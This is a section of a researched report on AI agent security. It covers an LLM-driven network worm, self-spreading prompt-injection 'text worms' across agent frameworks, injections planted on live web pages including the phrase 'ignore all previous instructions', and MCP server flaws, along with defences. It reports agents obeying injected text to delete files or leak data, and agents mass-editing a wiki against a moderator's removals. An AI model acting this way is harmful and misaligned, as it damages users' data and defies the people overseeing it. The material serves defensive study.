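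It also gained administrator access about as often through general weaknesses (55% of attempts) as through catalogued flaws (52%), with each machine weighted equally. Attackers can often find published code for exploiting a catalogued flaw, but usually not for a general weakness, which takes a different form on each system. Home-made checkouts and other one-off website code mostly have general weaknesses, and vulnerability records contain almost nothing about such code.

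Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about these flaws while it ran, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It could therefore start using new flaws during an outbreak, whereas Slammer and Code Red could each use only the flaw its author had chosen.

### What the differences still cost the worm

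Differences between machines greatly slowed Guan and colleagues' worm. It took about five days to reach half of the network, or roughly seven hours per new machine, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Slammer reached most of its victims within minutes. A company that checks its network every day would have a fair chance of noticing Guan and colleagues' worm before it had spread far, although faster models will make it spread faster.

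The worm also spread at a steady rate at first, instead of doubling at regular intervals as the epidemic equation predicts, probably because its copies shared limited computing power. All 15 experiments used the same 30 GPUs, so each experiment could make only about ten requests to the model at a time, and new copies had to compete with old ones. In a real outbreak, the speed would depend on how many GPUs the worm captured, and most small companies have none that could run this model.

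Web applications were among the harder targets. Success rates ranged from 34% to 49% for web attacks, attacks on Windows privileges and attacks using stolen passwords, compared with 72% for attacks such as taking full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account. The model had to work out the structure of an unfamiliar site from the site's responses, and it often invented addresses that didn't exist. In a quarter of all failed exploitation attempts, the worm identified the right type of flaw but couldn't find the component that contained it.

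This is some of the best evidence that accidental friction still hinders an AI attacker, at least one using a small model. An agent-facing interface would list a site's operations and their inputs, so the worm would have to guess fewer of those addresses, but the flaw itself would still have to be reachable through the listed operations. Guan and colleagues did not test agent-facing interfaces, so the size of the effect is unknown. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes even without help from the site.

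Guan and colleagues say each additional machine costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the computing power. That is slightly overstated, since a criminal could instead make money from a stolen GPU in other ways, such as mining cryptocurrency. But the $5 adaptation cost in the worked example may be an overestimate for an attacker who doesn't pay for computing. Such an attacker would mainly need time to attack varied systems.

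### How much the test network resembles a real one

Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* quotes David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, calling the work on the worm a "wake-up call". Lie was not directly involved, but several of the researchers work at his university, and they thank him for feedback on the paper. Page (2026) reported in *You can't patch your way out of it* that not all experts saw a reason to panic.

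The experiment's design supports that calmer view. The researchers planted a flaw in every machine, so the worm never had to search through hundreds of secure machines to find a weak one. Nobody was defending the network, and it had no antivirus or intrusion detection software. The worm also behaved in consistent ways that security software could learn to recognise. However, Guan and colleagues left out concealment on purpose, so a criminal's version might be harder to spot.

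The researchers tested whether the worm could run its own model separately from whether it could spread. In the main runs, the model stayed on the laboratory's shared GPUs. In another test, they gave the worm administrator passwords for five machines with GPUs, and it set up a working model and a new copy of itself in 69% of 32 attempts. Both parts worked, but no single experiment has yet had the worm break into a machine, install a model there and use that model to attack the next machine. The team had also written tools in advance to handle most of the copying, because the model made too many errors on its own.

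The headline claim that "you can't patch your way out of it" is partly right. Installing updates would have closed many of the worm's routes, and it used no undisclosed flaws. But there is no patch for a default password. Patching one widely shared flaw would have stopped WannaCry, whereas an owner facing this worm has to fix whatever is wrong with each machine.

Dividing the network might have helped more than varying its software. Every machine in the test could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. If the cameras can't contact the payroll server, a compromised camera can't use even a clever attack against it. Online shops can't protect their public pages this way, because anyone on the Internet has to be able to reach those pages. But they can divide the systems behind them, for example by putting the server that answers agents' requests on a separate network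 from the one that stores customer records.

### From Morris II to three different agent frameworks

Worms made of text are a self-copying form of indirect prompt injection. They exploit trust rather than a flaw in the code, so they don't need to break into a computer. Three Israeli researchers created an early example in 2024. According to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*, they built an email system with AI assistants to test the worm and named it Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm.

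Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes Ben Nassi, one of the researchers behind Morris II, on how the worm worked. The assistant saved incoming emails in a database and consulted them when it wrote replies. If a saved email contained the worm, the assistant could reveal private data and include the worm's text in its reply. The recipient's assistant then saved that text. The researchers demonstrated this with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which come from competing companies. But they used their own email system, so the demonstration did not show whether the same text could move between assistants built by different people.

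Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested a worm on three open-source agent frameworks in real use, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. A framework is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and messages. The attacker could only place text where an agent might read it, such as in a group chat. The text passed through three agents on different frameworks without anyone adapting it or clicking on anything. It also got agents to leak data and reached agents with more privileges than the first one had. Zha and Wang report that the attack worked with every model they tried, but they don't give success rates for each.

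The text survived because an agent can save part of a message in a file, then load that file hours later as part of its own instructions. Zha and Wang found 31 places in the three frameworks where this could happen. The attack doesn't depend on how programmers wrote the code that reads the file, so rewriting that code in another language wouldn't help.

This is strong evidence that different code doesn't stop a text worm, but the three frameworks were more alike in design than three programs picked at random would be. Zha and Wang chose them because they all kept files between sessions, fed those files to the model and connected to messaging services. An agent with no lasting memory, which is enough for a task like ordering coffee, might have stopped the worm from spreading.

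The same researchers propose a defence that redesigns the agent to track which saved text came from outside and prevent that text from returning later as a trusted instruction. The defence also limits what an agent may do after reading outside material. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and they report that ordinary tasks still worked. The limits could be awkward for an email assistant, though, because it has to read outside messages and act on them.

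### What makes an agent pass a text on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this sort of spread in more detail in *Mind Viruses*. The researchers are from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL. They use "mind virus" for an idea or goal that spreads because agents that adopt it try to pass it on. The agents in their experiments communicate openly, and one has to persuade the next to adopt the idea or goal.

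In one set of experiments, six agents worked together on a software project. The researchers instructed one of them to promote an idea. The ideas ranged from whale conservation to the supremacy of AI over humans. They counted another agent as infected only if it clearly advocated the idea in its own memory file at the end. Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. In one trial, agents abandoned their assignment and began writing software to translate whale sounds.

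The texts spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest. They had evolved in a team where the first agent could message everyone, and most failed at the second step. Counting how many agents one infected agent can persuade may therefore exaggerate how far a text will spread.

Another set of experiments tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The newly infected agent then met a fresh one, and so on for up to ten meetings. Ideas often changed as they spread. A text about American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on the type of computer they were running on. The altered text was still spreading, but it no longer promoted anything its author would have wanted.

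Texts that asked for a specific action changed less as they spread, because agents usually copied them word for word. One such text got agents to create a file advertising an invented cryptocurrency, and another got them to delete a user's files. An agent that had saved a text in the file it loaded at the start of every session infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% when the agent had saved the text elsewhere, mostly because it never brought the subject up.

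Exact copying helps a text keep its effect, but it also gives defenders something to search for, like the fixed code of an old worm. Guan and colleagues' program could write something new for each target and still work, whereas text that agents rewrote for each reader tended to lose its effect. However, Zha and Wang produced text that kept working after agents had summarised it, so a filter that looks only for exact copies would not be enough.

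### A short warning and a busy agent

The most effective defence in these experiments was also the easiest to implement. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the agents' standing instructions, warning them about self-spreading patterns of thought. This reduced infection almost to zero, and it still worked against new texts the researchers developed specifically to overcome it. In many conversations, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to delete the text from its files.

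A one-paragraph warning is unlikely to stop every determined attacker, though it takes almost no effort to add. The researchers used a fairly simple search to develop their attack texts and didn't combine them with the best known techniques for getting models to ignore their rules. Attackers who can keep trying defeat other defences that rely on a model's judgement, as they did with randomised prompts.

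Agents with no task and no defined role were the easiest to infect. Those with coding work spread the text less, mainly because they continued with the work and did not return to the text. Agents trusted messages less when the researchers told them the messages came through a social network. On a simulated social network, where the text competed with unrelated posts, the same search found no text that could spread. The researchers got moderate spread there only with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and only by combining the text with conventional malware.

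They also looked at activity on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading text but no sign that any had been very successful. A shopping agent on a product page is more like these distracted agents than like the idle pairs in the chain experiments, because it has a specific job and reads the worm's text alongside a lot of other material.

### Whether different models resist the same text

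Papadopoulos and colleagues compared several models and found that a model's resistance to following a text depends on the text as well as the model. Software researchers once argued about whether two operating systems would share a flaw, and the equivalent question for agents is whether two models will follow the same text.

| Model | Ideas about the welfare of AI | AI supremacy | Texts that asked for an action |
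|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spread | Did not spread | Did not spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread | Spread |

The researchers developed most of the action texts against Claude Haiku 4.5. The texts usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, and GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku, so an attacker could have reached models from three companies with the same texts. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the text from its own files and warned the next agent instead of infecting it. The researchers tried and failed to develop even harmless action texts for Sonnet. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, although it sometimes complied when it had no defined role.

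These results fit the TRAP benchmark, where injections that fooled GPT-5 usually fooled other models too. TRAP tested injections that didn't copy themselves, and Papadopoulos and colleagues report results separately for each model, so neither experiment directly measured how fast a worm would spread among agents that run on different models. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect an idea to survive less well in a more varied population.

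By a rough calculation, a mixture of models would stop some outbreaks completely, as dividing sites into groups did in the epidemic model. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that if an infected agent has probability p of infecting each agent it meets, the text will tend to spread exponentially when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. If p is about one half, close to the rate in their chains, meeting more than two others is enough. If only one agent in ten runs on a susceptible model, p falls to about one in twenty, and each infected agent has to meet more than twenty others for the text to spread this way.

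That calculation assumes agents meet at random. Agents inside one company often all run on the same model, so a text could spread quickly there even if most agents elsewhere resisted it. An attacker could also combine texts that each work on a different model. A busy agent on the web might also meet far more than twenty others, though most of those encounters would be brief.

### Is language itself a monoculture?

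Every agent that reads English can receive the same English instruction, whatever software it runs on. In that sense, natural language is a component these agents share, however much websites' code varies. Zha and Wang's three frameworks show this most clearly.

But an agent can read a text without obeying it. In terms of Sommerfeld's old distinction between protocols and implementations, language is like a protocol that all agents have to share, and a model's tendency to follow what it reads is more like an implementation, which developers can change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described the worm and refused to obey it. If the problem lay in language alone, neither that refusal nor a one-paragraph warning would have been possible.

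Models may still share more than their developers intend. When Papadopoulos and colleagues asked several companies' models to write self-spreading texts, most chose similar themes, including consciousness, resonance and science-fiction networks, probably because they were trained on much of the same writing. Removing these themes made the harmful texts less effective on average, though some spread well without them. Using agents from five companies may therefore protect less than using five independent agents, as with programs written by language models.

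Improvements can also reach many agents at once. OpenAI trains an automated attacker called GPT-Red to find prompt injections that work on its models. In June 2026, while OpenAI was using it to train GPT-5.6, GPT-Red found injections that got a model to copy them into its own output. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes OpenAI's examples from email, files and the workplace chat service Slack. In the simplest example, an email contained a hidden instruction to reply in Spanish and quote the entire message, so the assistant's reply contained the instruction too.

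OpenAI observed self-copying text only in simulations, and its published examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents infecting each other. The email and file examples show that an automated search can discover such text when developers reward it for doing so. They used versions of GPT-5.4-mini as both attacker and victim, so they don't show whether the same text would work on another company's model.

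CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by adding self-copying to the attacks its future models face in training. Earlier training against GPT-Red seems to have helped with other injections, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injections. That test covers attacks placed straight into a prompt, so resistance to text hidden in a web page may not have improved as much. If the training works against worms, every agent that uses the new models will benefit.

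### What a text worm would need on the web

In these experiments, agents could write emails, shared files and messages to other agents. A text worm on the web would also need agents that can write where other agents will read. An agent that can only read reviews and buy coffee might follow a hidden instruction, but it couldn't leave a copy for the next shopper's agent. If agents could also post reviews, each infected one could copy the instruction onto another shop's page.

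Standard interfaces could make it easier for a worm to get an agent to post a review. Today an agent has to find each site's review form, and some sites have a CAPTCHA or require a past purchase. If thousands of shops offered a review-posting tool with the same name, the worm's text could name that tool, and the instruction would probably work almost everywhere. Shai-Hulud similarly relied on npm's standard procedure for publishing packages. None of the experiments tested this, and capable agents could often find an ordinary review form anyway.

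The risk comes from letting the same agent read strangers' text and publish. Shops could offer agents standard tools for searching and buying, but ask the shopper to approve the exact wording of any review before the agent posts it. This would add a few seconds of friction for honest reviewers, and a worm could spread through reviews only if a shopper approved each one that carried it.

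## Incidents and safeguards on deployed sites

A worm that spread through a standard review-posting tool would need many sites to offer one, and for most of 2026 hardly any did. In April, Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out redirects, ad servers and others that agents have little reason to visit. Jesus and Morrison report in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* that 78% of the sites had a robots.txt file, but only 3.9% could send a page as Markdown, a plain-text format that uses fewer tokens than HTML. Fewer than 15 sites published an MCP Server Card or an API Catalog, which are files that list the operations a site offers to agents. A site can run an MCP server without either file, so the scan probably missed some servers.

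The WebMCP figures were lower still. freeCodeCamp's *A Developer's Guide to WebMCP* describes a scan of 111,076 popular sites that found none using it. The scan looked for an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends with a page, so it could have missed tools that pages register with JavaScript. A July survey by Spronta, cited in Lumar's guide to WebMCP, also found almost no deployment outside demonstrations.

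On 5 August, Shopify turned on its tools for every shop built with Liquid. All three counts are older than that, so they are weak evidence about online shops today. Most sites that now have WebMCP probably never decided to adopt it and got it from Shopify, with the same code and defaults.

MCP servers are more numerous, but many have nothing to do with a public website. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted 16,956 MCP servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and 2,437 in the Smithery registry. These are programs that people can download and run, often on their own computers. Counts of servers that anyone can reach over the Internet range from about 8,000 to more than 21,000, depending on how strictly researchers check that a server responds.

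Agents' share of web traffic is harder to measure. An agent working inside a shopper's browser sends much the same requests as the shopper would, so a site can't count it unless it identifies itself. Galilee, Papper and Galloni write in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that well-behaved bots send Cloudflare's customers billions of requests for pages that haven't changed. We can't calculate agents' share from that figure because it combines crawlers with agents acting for a person, and it is given without a total to compare it with.

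### Missing locks on MCP servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers and checked what authentication each required before a stranger could use its tools. About 41% required none, 29% required a fixed key, and 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over the password.

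The 41% figure overstates the risk, because most of the open servers in a random sample the researchers checked were tests or demonstrations with nothing worth stealing. But one was a company's server, meant for internal use and connected to its customer database without authentication, so anyone who could connect could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over an account. The sample leans towards weaker servers because the researchers started with 1,118 that let new agents register automatically and had to drop 316 whose strict company access controls kept them out.

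The most common fault, found on 96.6% of the tested servers, involved that automatic registration. Services could once approve each new app by hand because there were few of them. An MCP server has to handle agents its owner has never heard of, so many servers let any program register itself, including an attacker's. This is the clearest example in this record of an agent-friendly design removing a step that had protected people. In November 2025, the protocol's maintainers changed the specification to prefer a different way for agents to identify themselves, and kept automatic registration mainly for older software.

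Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and attacked the tools themselves. He confirmed 640 servers in July 2026, tested 414 and found 68 flaws serious enough to report, including SQL injection and ways to make a server send requests into its host's private network. He also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but that figure includes any that asked for a fixed key, so it doesn't measure how many were left open. Some of the evidence is indirect. In one case, he inferred that a server had contacted an internal address because it took 11.9 seconds to reply instead of its usual 0.3. When he wrote, 49 of the 68 flaws were still confidential, so outsiders couldn't check them.

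SQL injection can also happen without MCP, for example through a shop's ordinary search box. But every MCP server will list its tools on request, with their descriptions and inputs, and the specification doesn't require a login for this. Padilla could therefore use one testing program on 414 servers whose owners had built them separately. An attacker could do the same, and this is about the closest evidence from deployed sites that adapting an attack to each new site takes little work. It doesn't show that attacking ordinary websites takes more work, because scanners for those also run on many sites, and nobody ran one on these owners' pages to see whether it would have found fewer flaws.

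These servers have little in common beyond their protocol. Each owner sets up keys, permissions and network access separately, and many evidently get it wrong, as participants in the Air Force workshop would have expected. Many servers are also short-lived. More than 40% of those Padilla confirmed in one scan were gone three days later, which suggests that people were experimenting rather than running a business on them.

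Shared components have also caused trouble. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) cites an earlier study of MCP marketplaces that found "dependency monocultures", in which many projects rely on the same packages. In July 2025 the software company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a component with more than 437,000 downloads that connects agents on a desktop computer to remote MCP servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. The developer had released a fix a few weeks before the disclosure, but someone had to install it on each computer, and download counts don't show how many people did.

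### Instructions planted on live pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the largest survey of trust attacks, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions". After removing articles and tutorials about prompt injection from the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections.

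Most of these prompt injections came from site operators rather than criminals. In the main collection, operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites, and fewer than 2% were in comments or other text that visitors had added. The most common one was an instruction to return random numbers. Thousands were meant to stop AI companies from reusing the site's content or personal data, or to make a bot reveal itself in a form or a chat. Only 13 were attempts to steal information. In effect, site owners have been using prompt injection as deliberate friction, like a home-made CAPTCHA.

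People also copy these texts with very little change. Only 54 templates made up 95% of the cases, and one appeared on 1,018 hosts. So people don't seem to adapt an injection to the site it sits on. This fits the laboratory finding that the text of an attack doesn't depend much on a site's code.

The injected texts rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections. The models followed the injection 3.9% of the time when given a page as plain text, and 1.1% of the time when given a structured snapshot of the same page, which preserves information about what is visible. But the models had none of an agent's tools or permissions, and most of the injections were crude. An attacker who tested an injection against a particular agent would succeed more often.

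Google ran a similar search of two to three billion pages a month. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying that few pages used the advanced methods researchers published in 2025, and that attackers didn't yet seem to be using that research on a large scale. Google left social media out of its search, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that theirs may underrepresent it, so both could have missed injections in strangers' posts. Khodayari and colleagues also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

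Security companies have found fewer but more malicious cases. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount, with hidden text telling an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security firm Forcepoint found ten texts with instructions aimed at AI agents, some meant to trigger payments or delete data. The magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that another firm, Zscaler, found two campaigns that first raised their pages in the search rankings so that agents would find them. These companies sell protection against such attacks, and they mostly document attempts. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such text fooling an ad-checking system in use.

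An incident that involved no hidden text did more visible harm. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months in 2026 and fought the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. That is close to 200 edits a day. A wiki lets visitors edit its pages through an ordinary form, so the agents needed no special interface to overwhelm it.

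| What went wrong | Kind of attack | Without a standard interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records open to anyone who connected | Configuration | Possible, since companies leave ordinary databases open too |
| Faulty automatic registration of agents | Configuration and technology | Much less likely |
| SQL injection in MCP servers | Technology | Yes, in ordinary forms, but harder to find |
| Commands run through mcp-remote | Technology | No |
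| Hidden instructions on web pages | Trust | Yes |
| Mass edits to a wiki | Trust | Yes |

The trust attacks, which laboratory tests suggest are the hardest to prevent, worked without a standard interface. The interface itself has contributed to problems on the server side, mostly through mistakes that careful owners can fix. None of these incidents involved WebMCP, but most shops have had its tools only since August.

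### Signed requests and borrowed trust

Several companies want to replace accidental friction with checks that stop hostile agents and let honest ones through. The simplest check is to find out whose agent is visiting. Today a program can put any name in the line of a request that identifies the browser or bot, so a scraper can pose as a well-known agent.

Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), replaces that name with a signature. The company behind an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a fixed address on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the coffee shop's site checks the signature with the published key. The shop then knows which company is behind the agent and can admit it, turn it away or give it a lower limit.

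Signing stops impersonation. It doesn't stop a criminal who signs with their own new key, because anyone can make one. It also doesn't help when malicious instructions in a review take control of a legitimate agent, because the agent's signature on the bad order will still be valid. Shoppers who use a big company's agent should notice no difference, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home may find that shops treat a valid signature from an unknown name as suspicious. Neither of Cloudflare's two posts about the scheme reports a trial that measures how much abuse it prevents.

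A second scheme lets sites vouch for the person behind an agent. Many sites already know from logins and past purchases that a customer is probably genuine. With Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, such a site can give the customer's agent a token. The agent can show this token to another site, such as a coffee shop's, as evidence that a site the shop trusts has vouched for the visitor. The token doesn't reveal who the visitor is.

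PACT is aimed at bulk abuse by bots with no history. It raises the cost of each target because attackers need a supply of tokens. Whether it raises the cost enough depends on how easily criminals can get tokens. Herley cited a market where hijacked computers sold for less than 20 cents each. If every hijacked computer had a logged-in account that could earn one token, a token would cost about as much as the computer, and spam that brings in $3 per site would still be profitable. Issuers would have to ration tokens and give them only to accounts that are hard to fake.

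The tokens disadvantage people without a history, such as new customers and those who avoid accounts for privacy. A shop could offer them a CAPTCHA or an ordinary login instead, but they would still face the friction that the tokens remove for everyone else. As with Web Bot Auth, Galilee and colleagues describe how the tokens should work but give no results from use.

### Rate limits and who does the counting

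Rate limits are a much older safeguard, and agents make them both more necessary and harder to set. In *Agent-Friendly HTTP API Profile*, Gaikwad (2026) notes that one task can turn into many calls and that agents often retry. He suggests limiting the total size or cost of responses instead of the number of requests. When a visitor goes over the limit, the site refuses the request and states in machine-readable form how many seconds to wait, and a well-behaved agent does so. His text is an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and is due to expire on 1 January 2027, but most of its advice is sensible for any site that offers operations to software.

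A limit of, say, 20 edits a day for new accounts would have made the flood on the German wiki far smaller, unless the agents had opened more accounts. It would also have annoyed enthusiastic new volunteers. Sites have used such limits against password guessing and scraping for decades, and attackers are well known to evade them by spreading their requests over many addresses.

More importantly, an attacker who sends one request to each of 10,000 shops never exceeds any shop's rate limit, and a shared interface makes this attack easy. Only a company that sees traffic to many shops at once, such as Shopify or Cloudflare, could notice the attack and slow it down. It would also need a way to tell that the requests came from the same source, and signed identities could help with that.

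That makes the web depend more heavily on those companies. Galilee and colleagues write that Cloudflare "sits in the middle of all of this by design". They answer concerns about this dependence by pointing out that the specifications are open and site owners can choose other suppliers, but they also warn that a few companies could come to control identity and payments.

Openness protects against lock-in to one company's software, but it has less effect on who decides which agents to trust. A coffee shop owner won't assess thousands of agent developers, and will probably accept whatever list of trusted agents comes with the shop's hosting. Cloudflare serves more than a fifth of websites, so if its list left out a small developer's agent, that agent could lose access to a large part of the web. If a thief stole a major agent's signing key, every site that trusted the key would admit the thief.

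A stolen key would at least get quick attention, and the agent's developer could withdraw it for everyone at once, much as early patches at the largest hosts protected many sites in the PHP emergency. Exclusion would probably be a longer-lasting problem, because a developer left off a list may have no way to appeal, and the shops that lose sales as a result won't know. PACT could concentrate trust in a similar way, since the companies with the most logged-in customers would issue the tokens that most sites accept. Sites could reduce both risks by accepting tokens from several issuers and keeping a slower way in for unrecognized visitors.

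### Checks behind the tools

A site should check what a visitor may do as well as who they are. When an agent calls `update_checkout` with a cart number, the server should look up the account behind the request and the cart's owner, and refuse if they differ. It has to do this on every call, whether the request comes from a tool or a page. Gaikwad adds that a site must never leave the decision to the agent's instructions, because injected text can override them.

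This check directly addresses broken authorisation, which varied software does nothing to fix. Honest users don't notice it, and it doesn't depend on how a model behaves, so a developer can test it by trying to open someone else's cart. It matters more than the design of the interface because, as the Vela tests showed, a narrow set of tools offers little protection while the same flaw remains elsewhere on the site. Gaikwad similarly notes that files that help agents discover a site's operations help hostile programs just as much, and can't replace permission checks or rate limits.

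A permission check can't detect that someone else is steering a customer's agent, because the agent has the customer's permissions. Narrow, short-lived credentials limit the damage. If the shopper's agent holds a pass that can only place orders at the coffee shop, a hidden instruction can't make the agent change the account's email address. However, the shopper has to grant access more often.

Gaikwad also proposes two safeguards against agents' honest mistakes, though they would do nothing against a determined attacker. If the connection drops while an agent is ordering, the agent may try again and buy the coffee twice. The site can prevent this by having the agent attach a unique key to each order. A repeated request with the same key then returns the first result instead of placing a second order. For actions that are hard to undo, a site can offer a trial run that reports what would change.

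Browsers also restrict which sites can provide and use tools, based on each site's origin, which is roughly its address. By default, other sites can't see a shop's WebMCP tools, even when they display the shop's page inside their own. To give a partner access, the shop must name the partner's origin in a setting called `exposedTo`, according to Chrome's security advice for websites (2026). An advertisement in a frame from another origin can't register tools on the shop's page unless the shop allows it, according to Chrome's overview of WebMCP (2026).

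So an advertiser in a frame can't add a false `create_cart` tool. But many shops load outside companies' scripts directly into the page, and the browser treats those scripts as the shop's own. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a malicious script loaded this way replaced a real tool and succeeded nearly every time. The origin rule wouldn't have stopped it. The defence that worked in their tests tracked which script had registered each tool, but Chrome's advice doesn't include it. Shops can reduce the danger by moving outside scripts into frames, but this will break some that need to read the page.

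Chrome's security advice for agent developers (2026) recommends an origin limit on the agent's side too. An agent sent to buy coffee should be able to contact only the coffee shop and its payment company, so that a hidden instruction can't make it send the shopper's details to an attacker's site. This works well for a repeat order but is awkward for a shopper who wants an agent to find the cheapest beans anywhere on the web, because nobody can list the relevant shops in advance.

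### Labels on other people's text

The poisoned review remains a problem despite these checks, because it reaches the agent through a real tool on an honest shop's page. Chrome's main defense is to have the shop label reviews and other outside text that a tool returns, using a setting called `untrustedContentHint`. The agent's software then separates the labeled text from the rest of the prompt, and the developer's instructions tell the model to treat it as information and never as a command.

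Chrome describes two ways to separate the text. The agent can put markers around it, which adds little text but fails if an attacker guesses the closing marker. Or it can convert the text to Base64, which encodes it as letters, digits and a few symbols. An attacker can't fake a marker inside the encoded text, but the encoded text takes up about a third more space. The model also has to decode the review before using it, and the instruction is then just as persuasive as before.

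Chrome's guidance says that models are open to prompt injection because they handle instructions and data as one stream of text. They are also probabilistic, so a defence that works once may fail the next time, which the guidance says makes it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". Gavish (2026), a member of Google's AI security team, takes the same view of the company's email and document products in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, saying that a company can't solve the problem once and move on.

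Chrome gives no test results for the label, but indirect evidence suggests that labels have some effect. Studies cited in *Ads for Agents* (2026) found that agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored", though the effect weakened when the agent's instructions named a booking platform as the party it worked for. Dorzhiev and Liu's randomised markers are a closer comparison, and one attack still got past them 38% of the time. The web survey also suggests that labels help, since models obeyed fewer injections when the page's structure showed where the text came from. A label seems likely to stop careless attacks and some careful ones, but it is not enough protection on its own to let an agent spend money.

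Chrome also suggests limits on length, such as 500 characters for a tool's description. Lee and colleagues' longest misleading description ran to 1,203 words, so an agent that enforced the limit would have rejected it. An attacker could still write a shorter one, which would probably work better. A more promising safeguard is a second model that receives the shopper's request and the proposed action but none of the page. If the shopper asked for coffee and the agent is about to add gift cards, the second model can flag the mismatch without processing the review that caused it. This requires an extra model call for each action checked, and it won't catch an attack that resembles the original request, such as one that sends the coffee to a different address that the second model has no basis for rejecting.

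### Who has to do the work

Chrome's guidance leaves much of this work to websites, although the underlying weakness is in the agents. In Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack Them*, website consultant Slobodan Manic argues that securing a tool is its author's job, not the agent's. He recommends adopting WebMCP, provided site owners review each tool as carefully as any other public entry point and mark any content that strangers may have written. But he warns that on most teams, the people who write the tools are web or marketing staff who want the site to look current, not security specialists.

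That warning is a good reason not to rely on websites, and the record of MCP servers suggests that thousands of separate owners are unlikely to do the work well. On the same day, Chrome also advised agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless it is marked as read-only. Its sample instructions tell agents to treat everything that comes from a WebMCP tool as untrusted, whether or not it is labelled. If agents follow that rule, a shop that forgets the label does less harm.

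The stronger reason to put the main burden on agents is that dishonest site owners won't label their text honestly, so labels can only help on sites with honest owners. Each shop's labels also protect only its own visitors, whereas a safeguard in an agent works on every site. However, websites have information that agents lack about where each piece of text came from. For most small shops, the platform could supply the labels, because Shopify's software can distinguish the merchant's text from customers' text.

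### Asking the shopper

As a last safeguard, a site can mark a tool as consequential, such as one that books a trip or transfers money, and the browser or agent then asks the user for approval before running it. Chrome suggests a separate mark for tools that only read data, so that agents can run a simple search without asking.

Confirmation works whether the bad action came from a hidden instruction, a hijacked tool or the agent's own mistake. It's also the only one of these safeguards that could stop the gift card purchase after everything else had failed. But a malicious site can try to avoid it by marking its payment tool as read-only, so the agent's developer needs separate rules for payments. Confirmation also wouldn't have stopped the less noticeable of Lee and colleagues' attacks, which stole data that the agent sent along with a correct order, because a shopper who saw "one bag of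 coffee, $18" would have approved it.

Chrome's advice cites no test of how often people catch a wrong order. Asking for approval takes a few seconds each time, but the bigger problem is that people who have to approve every search and every change to a cart will soon approve things without reading them. A shop and an agent would do better to ask only about payments, new delivery addresses and anything published under the customer's name, and to show the exact amount, address or wording in the browser's own window, where a script on the page can't alter it.
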